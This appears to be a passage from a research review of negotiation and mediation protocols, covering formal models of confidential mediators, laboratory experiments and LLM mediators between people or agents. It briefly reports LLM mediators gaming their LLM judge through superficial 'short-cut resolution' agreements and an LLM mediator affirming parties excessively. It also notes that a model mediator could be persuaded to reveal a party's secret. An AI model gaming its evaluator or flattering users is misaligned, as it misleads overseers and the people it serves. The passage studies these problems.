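| One strict, one tolerant | 86% | 99% for the strict voter, 51% for the tolerant one |

Each party does better by being strict, whatever the other does. A strict voter gets 99% instead of 84% against a tolerant opponent, and about 74% instead of 51% against a strict one. But if both are strict, each gets less than if both were tolerant, which makes the procedure a prisoner's dilemma. Watching the other side's votes helps only a little, because a voter needs several hundred proposals to recognise a strict opponent, and by then the parties have settled much of the contract's value.

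Klein and colleagues solved this by making the mediator tolerant, so that the parties can remain strict. Their revised mediator sometimes builds on a draft that a party has rejected, and each party marks its votes as strong or weak, so that a strong yes can override a weak no. The results average about 99% of the best joint value.

A party can still cheat by calling every vote strong, which earned the exaggerator 93% and its honest opponent 66%. The researchers therefore capped either party's lead in overrides at three. An honest party then earned 81% against an exaggerator's 78%, because the exaggerator wasted overrides on clauses it did not care much about. With two honest parties, the joint value was 98%, so the cap sacrificed almost no value.

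This is a clear protocol effect, because changing the mediator's rules makes honesty the better strategy while the parties' preferences stay the same. But the parties are formulas that can value any contract instantly and without error. An LLM agent that judged the same draft inconsistently would sometimes accept a loss by accident, like a tolerant voter whose temperature never fell. The mediator also needed 2,500 proposals per negotiation, because most random changes are bad.

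Klein and colleagues also tested a version of their protocol without a mediator. The parties took turns proposing changes, rolled dice to decide whether a rejected change went through, and paid each other in tokens for overrides. This version also reached 99% of the best joint value, in about 200 exchanges. It is a counterexample to the claim in *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) that negotiations over many linked issues almost always need a mediator to find outcomes that benefit both sides. The gain seems to require some tolerance for temporary losses, which either a mediator or a rule that both parties trust can provide. Later researchers have used the original mutate-and-vote procedure for other problems, such as assigning Wi-Fi channels in *Nonlinear Negotiation Approaches for Complex-Network Optimization* (2019).

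### A language model that holds the draft

A language model can write a sensible revision instead of changing a clause at random, so it should need far fewer drafts. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The participants were small groups of people discussing contested questions of British politics.

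Each member of a group first wrote a private opinion. The language model then drafted several statements that might express the group's common ground, and another model predicted how each member would rank them. The system applied a voting rule to these predicted rankings and showed the group the winning statement. Members criticised it, the model wrote revised versions, and the members chose among them. This procedure uses a single negotiating text drafted by a machine. Unlike in Klein and colleagues' algorithm, members explain their objections in words, and the system predicts most of the votes instead of asking for them.

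Across the experiments, which involved 5,734 participants, people's views tended to move closer together after the process. In a direct comparison, participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. That lead is modest, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. The successful statements gave weight to dissenting views while still following the majority.

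These results are encouraging for value conflicts, because the groups discussed what is right as well as who gets what. But endorsing a statement had no consequences for the participants and did not commit them to anything. Begin and Sadat were bound by the text they signed, and people may accept a vague sentence about immigration that they would fight over if it became law. The Habermas Machine shows that a language model can draft statements for people who disagree, but not that it can get them to a binding agreement.

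Andric's banking scenario would be a good way to test the single-text procedure on LLM agents. A mediator would draft a rule, the five parties would only criticise it, and they would vote on the final version. No agent would have to concede first. If agents without notes accepted drafts more often than they reached agreement by exchanging counter-offers, the protocol would explain the difference, provided the experimenter also scored the terms. Otherwise a mediator could get a rule accepted by making it so vague that it limited nobody's trading.

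## Confidential mediation between parties who hide information

A mediator who drafts a compromise has to find out what each party would accept, and the parties often have good reasons to hide it. A union that can sustain only a three-week strike will get a better offer if the employer believes it could hold out for six months. Every union has the same reason to claim six months, so the employer learns little from the claim. If the employer assumes a bluff and the union can hold out, both sides go through a long strike that an early settlement would have prevented.

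Lawsuits and wars can start the same way. The parties cannot solve the problem by telling each other how strong they are, because either can exaggerate without penalty and neither can verify the other's claims. A mediator can instead meet each party alone, in a session called a caucus, and then propose terms without revealing what either party said. This changes V in the earlier notation, because only the mediator sees the parties' reports.

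### A mediator that blurs its report

Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, worked out when such secrecy reduces conflict. In their model, two parties dispute a prize of size 1. Each is strong with probability *q* and weak otherwise, and knows only its own strength. A fight shrinks the prize to θ < 1. If the parties are equally strong, each expects θ/2 from a fight. A strong party fighting a weak one expects a share *p* of the remaining prize, or *p*θ. The model assumes that *p*θ > 1/2, so a strong party would rather fight a weak one than split the prize equally.

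The results depend on two ratios:

λ = *q* / (1 − *q*)

γ = (*p*θ − 1/2) / (1/2 − θ/2)

The parameter λ is the odds that a party is strong. The parameter γ is what a strong party gains by fighting a weak opponent instead of splitting equally, divided by what it loses by fighting a strong one. If λ is at least as large as γ, the risk of meeting a strong opponent is high enough that everyone accepts an equal split without a mediator.

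Suppose the prize is worth 100, a fight destroys 30, and a strong party takes all of the remaining 70 from a weak one. Two parties of equal strength get 35 each. Strong and weak parties are equally common, so λ = 1, and the payoffs give γ = 20/15 = 4/3. A strong party that doesn't know its opponent's strength expects (70 + 35)/2 = 52.5 from a fight, so it refuses an equal split of 50.

If the parties can tell each other how strong they are, a strong party that learns its opponent is weak will not accept less than 70, since it could get that by fighting. The weak party is left with 30 and would have done better to claim it was strong. The only deterrent to lying is the risk that two parties who both claim to be strong will fight. Suppose such a pair uses a shared random draw to settle on 50–50 with probability *s*, and otherwise fights.

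- An honest weak party gets 50 from a weak opponent and 30 from a strong one, which averages 40.
- A weak party that lies gets 70 from a weak opponent. Against a strong one it gets 50 with probability *s* and nothing otherwise. The average is 35 + 25*s*.

Weak parties will be honest only if 35 + 25*s* is no more than 40, so *s* can be at most 1/5. Two strong parties must therefore fight at least 80% of the time to keep the weak ones honest. Both parties are strong in a quarter of all pairs, so the overall chance of conflict is at least 20%.

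A mediator can do better with the rule in the right-hand column.

| Reports | Best honest direct talk | Confidential mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Both weak | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | 70–30 | 70–30 with probability 5/8, 50–50 with probability 3/8 |
| Both strong | 50–50 with probability 1/5, otherwise conflict | 50–50 with probability 1/2, otherwise conflict |
| Chance of peace | 80% | 87.5% |

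Both parties know this rule, but a strong party offered 50 cannot tell whether its opponent is strong or is a weak party that the mediator has given an equal split. The opponent is strong with probability 4/7 and weak with probability 3/7. Fighting would therefore bring the strong party (4/7 × 35) + (3/7 × 70) = 50 on average, which is no better than the offer, so it can accept. If it knew the opponent was weak, it would fight, because it would then expect 70.

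Because strong parties sometimes accept 50 from weak ones, pretending to be strong becomes less profitable. A weak party now expects 43.75 whether it lies or tells the truth. The mediator can therefore keep weak parties honest with a smaller threat, and two strong parties fight 50% of the time instead of 80%. The overall chance of conflict falls from 20% to 12.5%.

In this model, an arbitrator with the power to impose terms could only match the chance of peace that the mediator achieves by managing information well. The arbitrator would order a split of 62.5–37.5 between a strong and a weak party, which is the average of the mediator's two proposals.

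Hörner and colleagues find that a confidential mediator beats direct talk when fighting is very destructive (γ below 1) or when, as in the example, strong parties are neither too rare nor too common (λ between γ/2 and γ). If only a third of parties were strong, λ would be 1/2, which is below γ/2, and honest direct talk could do just as well. They prove the mediator's advantage over simple forms of direct talk. Longer conversations might narrow the gap, although they found no improvement when they simulated a second round of talk.

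When both parties report that they are strong, the mediator must also walk away half the time, even though a fight will probably follow and another proposal might have prevented it. If the parties expect the mediator to keep trying whatever they say, weak parties risk nothing by claiming to be strong, and mediation loses its advantage over direct talk. A program can follow a published rule for walking away, while a diplomat may find it hard to abandon talks that could still succeed.

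### When a go-between adds nothing

In *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, Fey and Ramsay (2010) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that a mediator who knows only what the parties reveal can achieve no more than the parties could by talking directly.

In their example, country 1 makes a single offer, and country 2 either accepts it or goes to war. Country 1 doesn't know how costly a war would be for country 2. Suppose the prize is worth 100, and country 1 would win it in a war with a probability of 40%, at a cost to itself of 10. Country 2's cost is equally likely to be 10 or 50, so war is worth either 50 or 10 to it. Country 1 can offer 50, which country 2 always accepts, or 10, which country 2 accepts only if its cost is high. Offering 10 gives country 1 an average of (90 + 30)/2 = 60, compared with 50 from the safer offer, so country 1 offers 10 and war follows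 half the time.

A mediator who asks country 2 about its costs doesn't help. If the mediator passes on the answer and country 1 believes it, a high-cost country 2 will claim low costs to get 50 instead of 10. If the mediator keeps the answer secret, country 2 has no reason to lie, but country 1 learns nothing and takes the same gamble as before.

Fey and Ramsay extend this to a broad class of disputes in which either side can reject the final terms and fight. Their proof shows how the parties could replace the mediator. Each announces its true costs and a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, which gives a random draw that neither side can rig alone. They then use this draw to choose among the outcomes the mediator would have recommended. The result holds for neutral and biased mediators, and for any number of private meetings.

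The two papers disagree because they assume that the parties hide different kinds of information. In Fey and Ramsay's model, each country already knows what a war would be worth to it. Its opponent's costs don't affect that value, so learning them gives it no new reason to reject a deal. In the model of Hörner and colleagues, the opponent's weakness makes a war more profitable. A strong party expects 52.5 from fighting an unknown opponent and 70 from fighting one it knows to be weak. Open talk reveals the weakness and makes the strong party unwilling to accept the equal split, but a confidential mediator can keep the weakness hidden.

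A protocol designer can judge how much a confidential mediator could help by asking whether learning one side's secret would change what the other side expects if talks fail. A defendant's undisclosed evidence would, because it changes the plaintiff's chances in court, but a buyer's maximum price usually would not, because the seller's income without a deal is the same either way. On this reasoning, a confidential mediator has more to offer two agents preparing for a lawsuit than two agents haggling over a price.

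Fey and Ramsay's result does not apply to mediators who have their own information. During the 1990 crisis between India and Pakistan, the American envoy Robert Gates used US intelligence and war games to persuade both governments that neither would gain from a war. Fey and Ramsay also cite work by Burcu Savun, in which the predicted chance of successful mediation was 39.7% for mediators with high information and 1.4% for those with none. Savun estimated how much a mediator knew from its embassies, trade and alliances with the parties. A state with all of these also has more ways to put pressure on the parties, so the gap probably isn't due to information alone.

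Their experimental evidence is less favourable than they suggest. In an experiment where 212 students simulated a border dispute between Ecuador and Peru, the theory correctly predicted that mediators who could only pass on messages would not raise the parties' benefits. But pairs with such a mediator were more likely to reach an agreement than pairs without one, which the theory doesn't explain. Real people may gain from a go-between for other reasons, such as having someone to keep the conversation going.

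### The mediator in the laboratory

Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested the blurring mediator with 144 participants, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College. As in the example above, the prize was 100 and shrank to 70 in a fight. Players were strong with probability 1/2 in half of the sessions and 1/3 in the other half. The computer changed the pairs and reassigned strength every round, so nobody could build a reputation.

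Every participant played in all three main conditions. In direct talk, each player sent the other a message claiming to be strong or weak, or stayed silent, and then demanded 30, 50 or 70 or walked out. With the computer mediator, players sent the message privately to a program that followed the optimal rule, and then accepted or rejected its proposal. A screen in the room displayed the rule throughout. In the third condition, another participant acted as mediator and could propose a 30–70, 50–50 or 70–30 split or quit, with no set rule to follow.

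| | Weak players who admitted it (*q* = 1/2) | Peace (*q* = 1/2) | Weak players who admitted it (*q* = 1/3) | Peace (*q* = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct talk | 31% | 57% | 30% | 49% |
| Computer mediator | 57% | 55% | 64% | 46% |
| Human mediator | 38% | 50% | 49% | 40% |

Confidentiality made weak players about twice as likely to be honest, as the theory predicts, but it did not produce more peace. In the theory's best case, the computer mediator would have achieved peace 87.5% of the time when half the players were strong and 77.8% when a third were. The actual rates were more than 30 percentage points lower, and no higher than when players talked directly. Human mediators did slightly worse than the computer. They were untrained, and when both players claimed to be strong, they quit too rarely to discourage lying.

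When half the players were strong, the extra conflict had two main causes. Many weak players still lied, so both players claimed to be strong more often, which made the program quit more often. Strong players who had reported honestly also rejected more than a third of the equal splits the program proposed to them. The mediator was there to make these splits possible, because they depend on hiding the opponent's weakness.

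These offers are fragile because a strong player offered 50 also expects exactly 50 from a fight when everyone is honest. If one weak player in ten lies, an offer of 50 is slightly more likely to mean a weak opponent, which raises the expected value of a fight to about 50.3 and makes rejection the better choice. Once strong players expect each other to reject, accepting has no advantage, because only weak opponents would also accept, and fighting them yields 70. With this much lying, the peace rate would be about 85% if strong players still accepted equal splits and about 53% if they all refused.

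The players behaved less drastically than that, and strong ones accepted most of their equal splits. Their mistakes added up to a large amount of conflict, but each player lost so little from them that they had hardly any reason to improve. When half the players were strong, 93% of strong players and 64% of weak ones lost less than 5% of what they could have earned against the opponents they faced.

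Casella and colleagues suggest changing the mediator's rule so that honesty and acceptance are clearly the best choices rather than tied with others. A mediator that doesn't blur its reports could reach 80% peace in theory when half the players are strong, and a few lies would not cause the same collapse. But this robustness may not be enough, because when a third of the players were strong, the optimal rule involved no blurring and peace still fell far short of the prediction.

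*When Does Mediation Work?* (Brunetti, Ferreira and Tarroux, 2026) also found no general benefit from mediation, in an experiment on bargaining where the difficulty was deciding what was fair. Participants did a task whose results could reflect either effort or luck, and their relative performance determined what each would get if they failed to agree. Some pairs then received a mediator's recommendation, others a mediator's view of what was fair, and others a recommendation that combined the views of several mediators.

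None of these systematically made agreements more common, faster or fairer. In preliminary results, participants who trusted the mediator did better on all three than those who bargained without one, especially with the combined recommendation. Brunetti and colleagues conclude that mediation works only when the parties trust the mediator. Another possible explanation is that people who trust mediators are easier to reach agreement with. Assigning some participants a mediator with a good record and others one with a poor record would separate the two explanations.

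### Private interviews after a deal

Telling a mediator the truth is risky mostly because the other side might use it while the terms are still open. In 1985, the negotiation scholar Howard Raiffa proposed a process he called a post-settlement settlement. After the parties reach a deal, a neutral third party interviews each side privately and proposes a better agreement, which replaces the first only if both accept.

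Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested the idea with a language model as the third party. They recruited 344 people online to negotiate a geography teacher's sale of a web domain to a small-business owner. In the treatment group, GPT-4.1 interviewed the buyer and seller separately after they reached a deal. It had read their negotiation but not their confidential instructions. A second prompt combined both interviews into a revised agreement.

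Both sides accepted the revision in 65 of 75 pairs, or 87%. The revised price matched the original in 73 pairs, but every revision included terms besides the price, compared with only 12 of the 75 original deals. Most revisions specified when and how the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer. Participants in the treatment group rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 in the control group.

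Yang and Nyarko explain why disclosure is safer at this stage. A buyer who needs the domain for an upcoming product launch will hide the deadline while the price is open, because the seller could use it to demand more. Once the price is fixed, the seller cannot raise it without the buyer's consent, so the buyer can reveal the deadline and the seller can admit to wanting a quick sale. If the revised deal is worse for either of them, the first deal stands.

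They also cite a procurement experiment by Onderstal and Yang in which suppliers knew which location the buyer preferred. Revealing this preference before the auction could increase competition and lower the price. Only 42% of suppliers recommended that location before the auction, but 94% of the winners did afterwards.

Revising a first deal partly answers the doubt that Yang and Nyarko raise by citing Fey and Ramsay. The first deal becomes the new fallback, so the parties no longer bargain over the price that gave them a reason to lie. But some of that incentive could return if the revision creates a large new gain. A buyer who tells the mediator that a fast transfer is worth thousands of dollars might see a higher price in the proposal. GPT-4.1 never raised the price, which may be one reason buyers accepted so readily.

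Earlier versions of the procedure were much less successful. In a study of 163 pairs with inefficient deals on a negotiation website, 52 pairs entered the post-settlement stage and only 21 improved their agreement. Those pairs had to reopen the bargaining themselves, and the software relied on preferences they had stated before the talks. A language model can collect current preferences and write the new terms, so the parties only have to accept or reject them. The 87% is not directly comparable, because the website scored each deal against the parties' stated preferences, whereas Yang and Nyarko infer from acceptance that the revision was better for both.

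The higher satisfaction is also hard to interpret. The control group had no conversation after their deal, so an interviewer's attention may have pleased the other participants as much as the new terms did. A comparison group that was interviewed but then received no proposal, or one with trivial changes, would show how much the terms mattered.

The experiment provides evidence that a confidential language model can improve deals, but it does not test whether one can prevent conflict. The interviews began only after both sides had agreed to a deal, so the model never mediated an impasse. Neither side could attack or punish the other, and the worst outcome was keeping the deal they had already accepted. By contrast, in the formal model by Hörner and colleagues, the parties have to reveal their strength before any terms are safe, and a failed proposal leads to a fight.

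Private interviews can also take place before the talks begin, which gives the parties time to prepare but brings back the risk of revealing too much too early. The parties may not know exactly what they want. In the theoretical model in *Shuttle Diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024), a mediator who goes back and forth between the parties in private helps each one gradually discover what a settlement is worth to it. This always allows an efficient settlement, while a procedure without the back-and-forth does not always allow one. The benefit comes from helping the parties think rather than from hiding one side's weakness from the other.

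Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, built such a preparation session using separate GPT-4o prompts to hold the conversation, estimate the person's preferences, check each message before it went out, and write a summary for a human mediator. Thirty-eight students prepared for a dispute with two roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty talked to the system and 18 to professional mediators, for about ten minutes each.

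Trust in the mediator and confidence in a good outcome rose by similar amounts in both groups. The system also estimated the students' preferences more accurately than the human mediators did. But it affirmed what students said in 36.6% of its messages, compared with 18.9% for the humans. Afterwards, students who had talked to the system considered the disputed issues slightly more important than before, while those who had talked to a human considered them less important. The difference was small and there were few students, but it suggests that a mediator that agrees with each party in private sessions could make both more stubborn when they meet.

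Bergen and Kraus then told the system to challenge vague answers and affirm less. With 22 new students, the affirmation rate fell to 16.8%. The researchers did not report whether the students also became more flexible. The roommates were fictional and no negotiation followed, so the study measured how prepared people felt rather than whether they settled.

### Confidential mediators between LLM agents

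No published experiment appears to have put a confidential mediator between LLM agents that hide their strength and can harm each other. Researchers have built LLM mediators for related purposes. *ProMediate* (2025) evaluates a moderator that intervenes in a negotiation among several parties. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) simulates disputants arguing cases such as the unauthorised use of a video game account, then measures whether they settle, how satisfied they are and how likely they are to go to court.

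The game that Casella and colleagues used would be easy to run with LLM agents. Each agent would learn its own strength and the payoffs, then play under one of three protocols: direct talk with a shared random draw, a mediator that reveals both reports, or a mediator that keeps the reports secret and makes its proposals less revealing. In theory, agents can reach peace in at most 80% of disputes under the first two protocols and 87.5% under the third. Detecting a difference of that size would take roughly 400 disputes per protocol, which is far easier to run in software than in a laboratory. The experimenter should record honesty and peace separately, since the students in the original experiment became more honest without becoming more peaceful.

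The mediator in this test should be a simple program, at least at first. A language model given a party's secret might reveal it accidentally, or an opponent might persuade it to. A program that outputs only a proposed split reveals no more than its rule allows, and it will end the mediation when the rule requires it.

LLM agents might also differ from the students in how readily they lie. An agent trained to be honest might admit its weakness even to an opponent. If every agent did so, nobody would need the threat of a fight to keep the others honest, and all the disputes could end peacefully without a mediator. But a weak agent would then get 30 from a strong opponent when it could have got 50 by claiming to be strong, so its owner would have a reason to replace it with one that lies.

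## When and how a mediator intervenes

The computer mediator in the experiment by Casella and colleagues only took two private reports and proposed a split. Human mediators choose whether to keep the parties in one room, when to interrupt, whether to suggest terms and how hard to push.

### Three styles of mediation

Researchers who study international crises sort mediation into three styles. A facilitative mediator keeps the parties talking, for example by carrying messages. A formulative mediator proposes terms. A directive mediator adds pressure or incentives, such as aid if a government signs, or sanctions if it refuses. In *Mediating International Crises* (2006), Wilkenfeld, Young and colleagues call this third style "manipulation". Carter used all three styles at Camp David.

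In the notation used earlier, facilitation mostly changes V and T, and formulation adds the mediator's proposals to M. A directive mediator also changes what the parties stand to gain or lose. Suppose a government values a peace deal at 40 and continued fighting at 50, so it refuses the deal. If the mediator promises aid worth 15 for signing, the deal is worth 55 and the government accepts. But if the aid stops two years later, the deal is worth 40 again, and the government has the same reason to fight as before. Incentives may also achieve little in a value conflict.

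Real crises show a similar pattern. Wilkenfeld, Asal and colleagues (2003) studied historical crises and simulated ones in which people negotiated. Historical crises with a mediator ended in agreement more often than those without, and tension was more likely to stay low in the long term. In the simulations, mediation also shortened the crisis and left the parties more satisfied. Directive mediators were more likely to get good results than purely facilitative ones.

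In *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes*, Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues (2006) studied crises from 1918 to 2001. Directive mediation did the most to raise the chance of a formal agreement and to help end the crisis, but facilitation did the most to reduce tension in the long term. The researchers recommend that mediators use a balance of styles.

Mediators were not assigned to these crises at random. A great power that can make threats may step in only when the stakes are high, while two governments that already want peace may need only a facilitator. That would make facilitation look better at producing lasting peace than it is. In a simulation, the experimenter can choose the mediator's style, which removes this bias when measuring whether the parties reach agreement, but the simulation ends too soon to show whether the peace would last.

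### Caucuses and solutions in ordinary disputes

Small lawsuits are easier to follow up, and the most detailed field evidence comes from the Maryland Administrative Office of the Courts' *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* (2016). When people arrived for a trial, a mediator offered to help them settle first. Researchers observed the sessions in four parts of the state and recorded what everyone did. They surveyed the parties before and after the sessions, phoned them three to six months later, and checked the court records after a year.

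The share of the session parties spent in caucus had no significant effect on whether they reached an agreement. But parties who spent a larger share in caucus were more likely to say that the mediator had controlled the outcome and pressured them into solutions. They were also more likely to return to court within a year for an enforcement action, in which one side asks the court to make the other comply.

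Eliciting solutions had nearly the opposite results. The mediator asks the parties what they would suggest, summarises the ideas and checks how each would work for them. This was the only technique that made agreement more likely, and it was associated with fewer returns to court. When mediators offered their own opinions and solutions, this had no significant effect on the day of the mediation, but months later the parties were less satisfied and less likely to say that the outcome was working.

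A Maryland Judiciary study of child custody mediation found the same advantage for eliciting, but mixed results for caucuses. Parents who spent more time in caucus were more likely to say that the mediator respected them and did not take sides. They also became more hopeless and less likely to believe they could work with the other parent. Judging mediators by how much parents liked them would therefore have encouraged more caucuses despite these worse outcomes.

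These results seem to conflict with the theory that confidentiality helps. In the model by Hörner and colleagues, private reports help because the mediator can hide one side's weakness from the other. A real caucus also hides what the mediator says, including any pressure to settle, and the Maryland parties reported considerable pressure. A program that takes a private report and returns a proposed split cannot apply such pressure.

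The causal claim is open to doubt, however, because the mediators chose when to caucus. *What works in alternative dispute resolution*, the journal version of the small-claims study, describes the design as quasi-experimental. The analysis adjusted for case complexity and hostility between the parties, but a mediator may notice trouble that surveys don't record. Welton, Pruitt and McGillicuddy (1988) found that community mediators tended to call caucuses when the parties were hostile, and that the parties were then less hostile and did more problem solving in private. If caucuses save some deals that would otherwise have failed, and those deals are fragile, the data would look much like Maryland's, with no fewer agreements but more returns to court. Randomly assigning the amount of caucus time would settle whether caucuses cause the additional returns.

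A mediator writing in Wolters Kluwer's *More on Field-Based Mediation Research* also objects that people behave differently with an observer in the room. That is probably true, but observers attended every session in the Maryland study, so their presence alone would not explain why sessions with more caucus time turned out worse.

The American Bar Association's *Report of the Task Force on Research on Mediator Techniques* (Wissler, 2017) reviewed 47 studies of what mediators do. Slides from the Supreme Court of Ohio give counts of the effects these studies found, and one study can contribute several.

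| Technique | Effects on settlement (worse / none / better) | Effects on the parties' views and relationship (worse / none / better) |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing the parties | 5 / 14 / 11 | 6 / 6 / 1 |
| Recommending terms or giving opinions | 2 / 21 / 19 | 8 / 12 / 7 |
| Eliciting the parties' suggestions | 0 / 2 / 4 | 0 / 3 / 2 |

Pressing the parties seems to resemble directive mediation in a crisis. It helps to get a settlement more often than it hurts, but it rarely improves how the parties see each other or the process. Eliciting has no negative results, though only five studies looked at its effect on settlement, compared with 25 for recommendations. Counting results this way also ignores the size and quality of each study. In *Which Mediator Techniques Are Most Effective*, Shack (2017) notes that the nature of the studies made it hard to draw broad conclusions.

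*Impact of Alternative Dispute Resolution on Responsibility, Empowerment, Resolution, and Satisfaction* (Charkoudian, 2016) covers small-claims cases in Maryland, where courts offered mediation to parties at random. Cases that settled in mediation were less likely to return for enforcement within a year. This does not by itself show that mediated agreements last longer than court judgments, because only the offer was random. People who settle may be the ones who would have paid anyway, so it is fairer to compare everyone who was offered mediation with everyone who was not.

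### Choosing the moment

A language model that drafts statements for a group, such as the Habermas Machine, speaks at points set by a procedure. In a live argument, a mediator also has to decide when to step in. *CC-MEDIATION* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with invented conversations between people from different countries. In one, Ryan from Cyprus and Mia from Singapore argue about what makes a good neighbour.

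GPT-4o mini played both speakers. They chatted about neutral topics until the software prompted them, at a turn chosen in advance, to disagree about a topic on which their cultures differ. Six other models then read each ten-turn conversation and picked the turn at which a mediator should intervene. The correct answer was the turn where the conflict began, which always fell between turns 3 and 8, so a random guess within that range would be right about 17% of the time.

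The models were right in 11% to 36% of the 158 test conversations. Lee and colleagues report accuracy below 33%, but two models scored slightly higher. Five of the six models were less accurate when asked to reason step by step before answering. In most errors, the model chose a turn too early. Five models chose a turn before the conflict in 64% to 84% of conversations, and three of those five never chose one after it.

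Lee and colleagues conclude that these five models tend to pick turns 2 to 4 whatever the conversation contains. A model that has read the whole conversation and sees a quarrel at turn 6 might sensibly recommend intervening at turn 4 to prevent it. If the models were choosing this way, their choices would shift with the timing of the quarrel, but they hardly shifted.

The models all date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best models could do in late 2026. After extra training on similar conversations, even the three smallest picked the right turn 92% to 98% of the time. But they may have learned to spot the join where the software inserted the conflict, which real arguments do not have.

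Lee and colleagues also assumed that the best time to intervene is the first turn of a quarrel. They did not compare this with waiting a turn or two to see whether the speakers would resolve it themselves, so their test measures how well a mediator notices a conflict more than how well it times an intervention.

The researchers scored what happened after the mediator spoke on a scale from −5 to 5. The score is higher when a speaker moves further towards accepting cultural differences and when the change lasts longer. Without guidance, the six models' average scores ranged from 0.68 to 1.44 when they intervened at the right turn. Written advice on how to respond to each kind of attitude raised every model's score, but by no more than 0.20.

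The models could apparently recognise the attitudes without this advice. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read a speaker's attitude from the internal activity of three of the models. Before the models replied, it was correct about 95% of the time. After a reply written without the advice, accuracy at the model's final layer was 83%. They infer that the models represent the speaker's attitude at first, but that this representation weakens as they write. The small gains from the advice suggest that this weakening is only part of the problem.

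When the models had to choose when to intervene, the scores became misleading. Before its extra training, Gemma 2 averaged 0.99 when it spoke at the wrong time and 0.66 when it spoke at the right time. If a mediator spoke too early, the software never inserted the conflict, so the conversation stayed friendly and the mediator received a high score. Outside the laboratory, a mediator could similarly be credited with resolving disputes that were about to end on their own.

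A protocol can also set when a mediator intervenes, instead of leaving the timing to the model. It could bring one in after every full exchange, after any threat, or whenever a party asks. Intervening after every full exchange or on request requires no judgement about when a conflict has begun.

### Choosing the technique

In *ProMediConv*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how a mediator should respond at each turn. They used software to turn 972 real cases from Chinese books on mediation into structured dialogues. Most of the cases were quarrels between neighbours, relatives, or workers and employers. In the test cases, LLM agents played the parties and a model played the mediator, with a limit of 20 turns. The mediator chose among eleven techniques, such as asking one party to see the other's side, citing the law together with moral duty, and enlisting a party's friend.

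With ordinary prompts, five general-purpose models resolved between 70% and 85% of the disputes. Two models built for legal work did worse, at 54% and 62%, and one of them tended to stall the talks with generic replies.

Wei and colleagues used the same model to write the mediator's messages throughout and changed only how the mediator chose a technique. Random choice resolved 68% of disputes. A small planning model, trained first on the real cases and then by trial and error in simulation, resolved 91% and needed about two fewer turns. Some of this 23-point gain probably comes from using the techniques in a better order, because one of the eleven is to conclude an agreement, and a mediator choosing at random might try that before hearing what the dispute was about. The simulated parties are also likely to be more forgiving than real ones, since they settled about two-thirds of the time even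 with a mediator that chose at random.

A language model judged whether each dispute was resolved, and the planner had trained on the same kind of judgement. Wei and colleagues found that mediators sometimes exploited this through "short-cut resolution", a superficial agreement that left some claims unaddressed. They propose also measuring the average change in the parties' attitudes over the dialogue. The trained mediator scored 0.99 on this measure, below the 1.09 of an untrained model that resolved only 77% of its disputes. As with the human mediators, the mediator that settled the most disputes did not change the parties' attitudes the most.

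*From Moderation to Mediation* (Li, Alnaibari and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on 737 hostile Reddit threads. Each model assessed the argument and wrote a message to calm it, and another model graded the result against a list of principles that people had checked. Average scores ranged from 7.81 to 8.41 out of 10, with Claude 4.5 models at the top and a three-billion-parameter Llama model at the bottom. The models differ greatly, so the narrow range of scores may reflect the grader, itself a small model, more than the mediators' skill.

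Li and colleagues then simulated how the Reddit users would have replied to mediating messages from six of the smaller models. No real user saw the messages. The simulated replies contained fewer toxic words and exclamation marks, but were almost as argumentative as before.

The comparison with messages by human mediators is more useful, although those came from a different set of threads. The models' messages were longer and much harder to read, and the human mediators asked more questions. If eliciting solutions works as well as the Maryland studies suggest, a model should ask the parties how to end the dispute rather than explain it to them. It should be easy to prompt a model to do this, and Li and colleagues' threads would be convenient for testing it.

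### When the disputants are LLM agents too

In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, LLM agents play the mediator and the disputants in 330 civil disputes from a database of China's Supreme People's Court. The procedure has fixed stages. The parties state their claims, the mediator proposes a solution, everyone bargains over it for up to five rounds, and the mediator then proposes final terms. The mediation succeeds only if every party accepts them.

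The researchers told the disputants to follow one of five strategies for handling conflict. A competing agent puts its own interests first and tries to dominate, while an avoiding agent withdraws. The table gives success rates with DeepSeek-V3.

| Strategy | One party follows it | All parties follow it |
|---|---|---|
| None assigned | 82% | 82% |
| Collaborating | 93% | 99% |
| Compromising | 95% | 99% |
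| Accommodating | 88% | 97% |
| Avoiding | 54% | 37% |
| Competing | 29% | 11% |

Most mediations failed if even one party competed. In a sample of 100 cases, rewriting the dispute to stress competition over resources also cut the success rate, from 92% to 55%. When all the parties competed in these resource disputes, only one case in 100 settled, compared with 90% when the parties collaborated.

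The researchers next let agents reconsider their strategy after each turn. The success rate of avoiding agents rose from 36% to 85% with DeepSeek-V3 and from 45% to 64% with another model, GLM-4-Plus. For competing agents, it rose from 18% to 44% with GLM-4-Plus but barely changed with DeepSeek-V3, going from 8% to 9%. An agent that has withdrawn has no particular reason to stay away once the talks look useful, but a competing agent may still decide to keep competing, and whether it does seems to depend on the model.

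Changes to the procedure had smaller effects than changes to the parties' strategies. In the sample of 100 cases with no assigned strategy, success fell from 92% to 87% without the opening statements, to 84% without the mediator's first proposal, and to 61% without the closing stage. Extra rounds of bargaining raised agreement only slightly and left satisfaction about the same. Switching all the parties from collaborating to competing cut success from 98% to 8% in the same sample. An order to dominate the other side is an extreme change, so these drops are not a fair comparison of how much protocols and parties matter. They do suggest that more time is unlikely to help much when parties are instructed not to give way.

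The mediator's contribution is harder to determine because all of these conditions included a mediator with the same style. Testing each style on the same disputes and agents could show whether a facilitative, formulative or directive mediator works best with competing parties.

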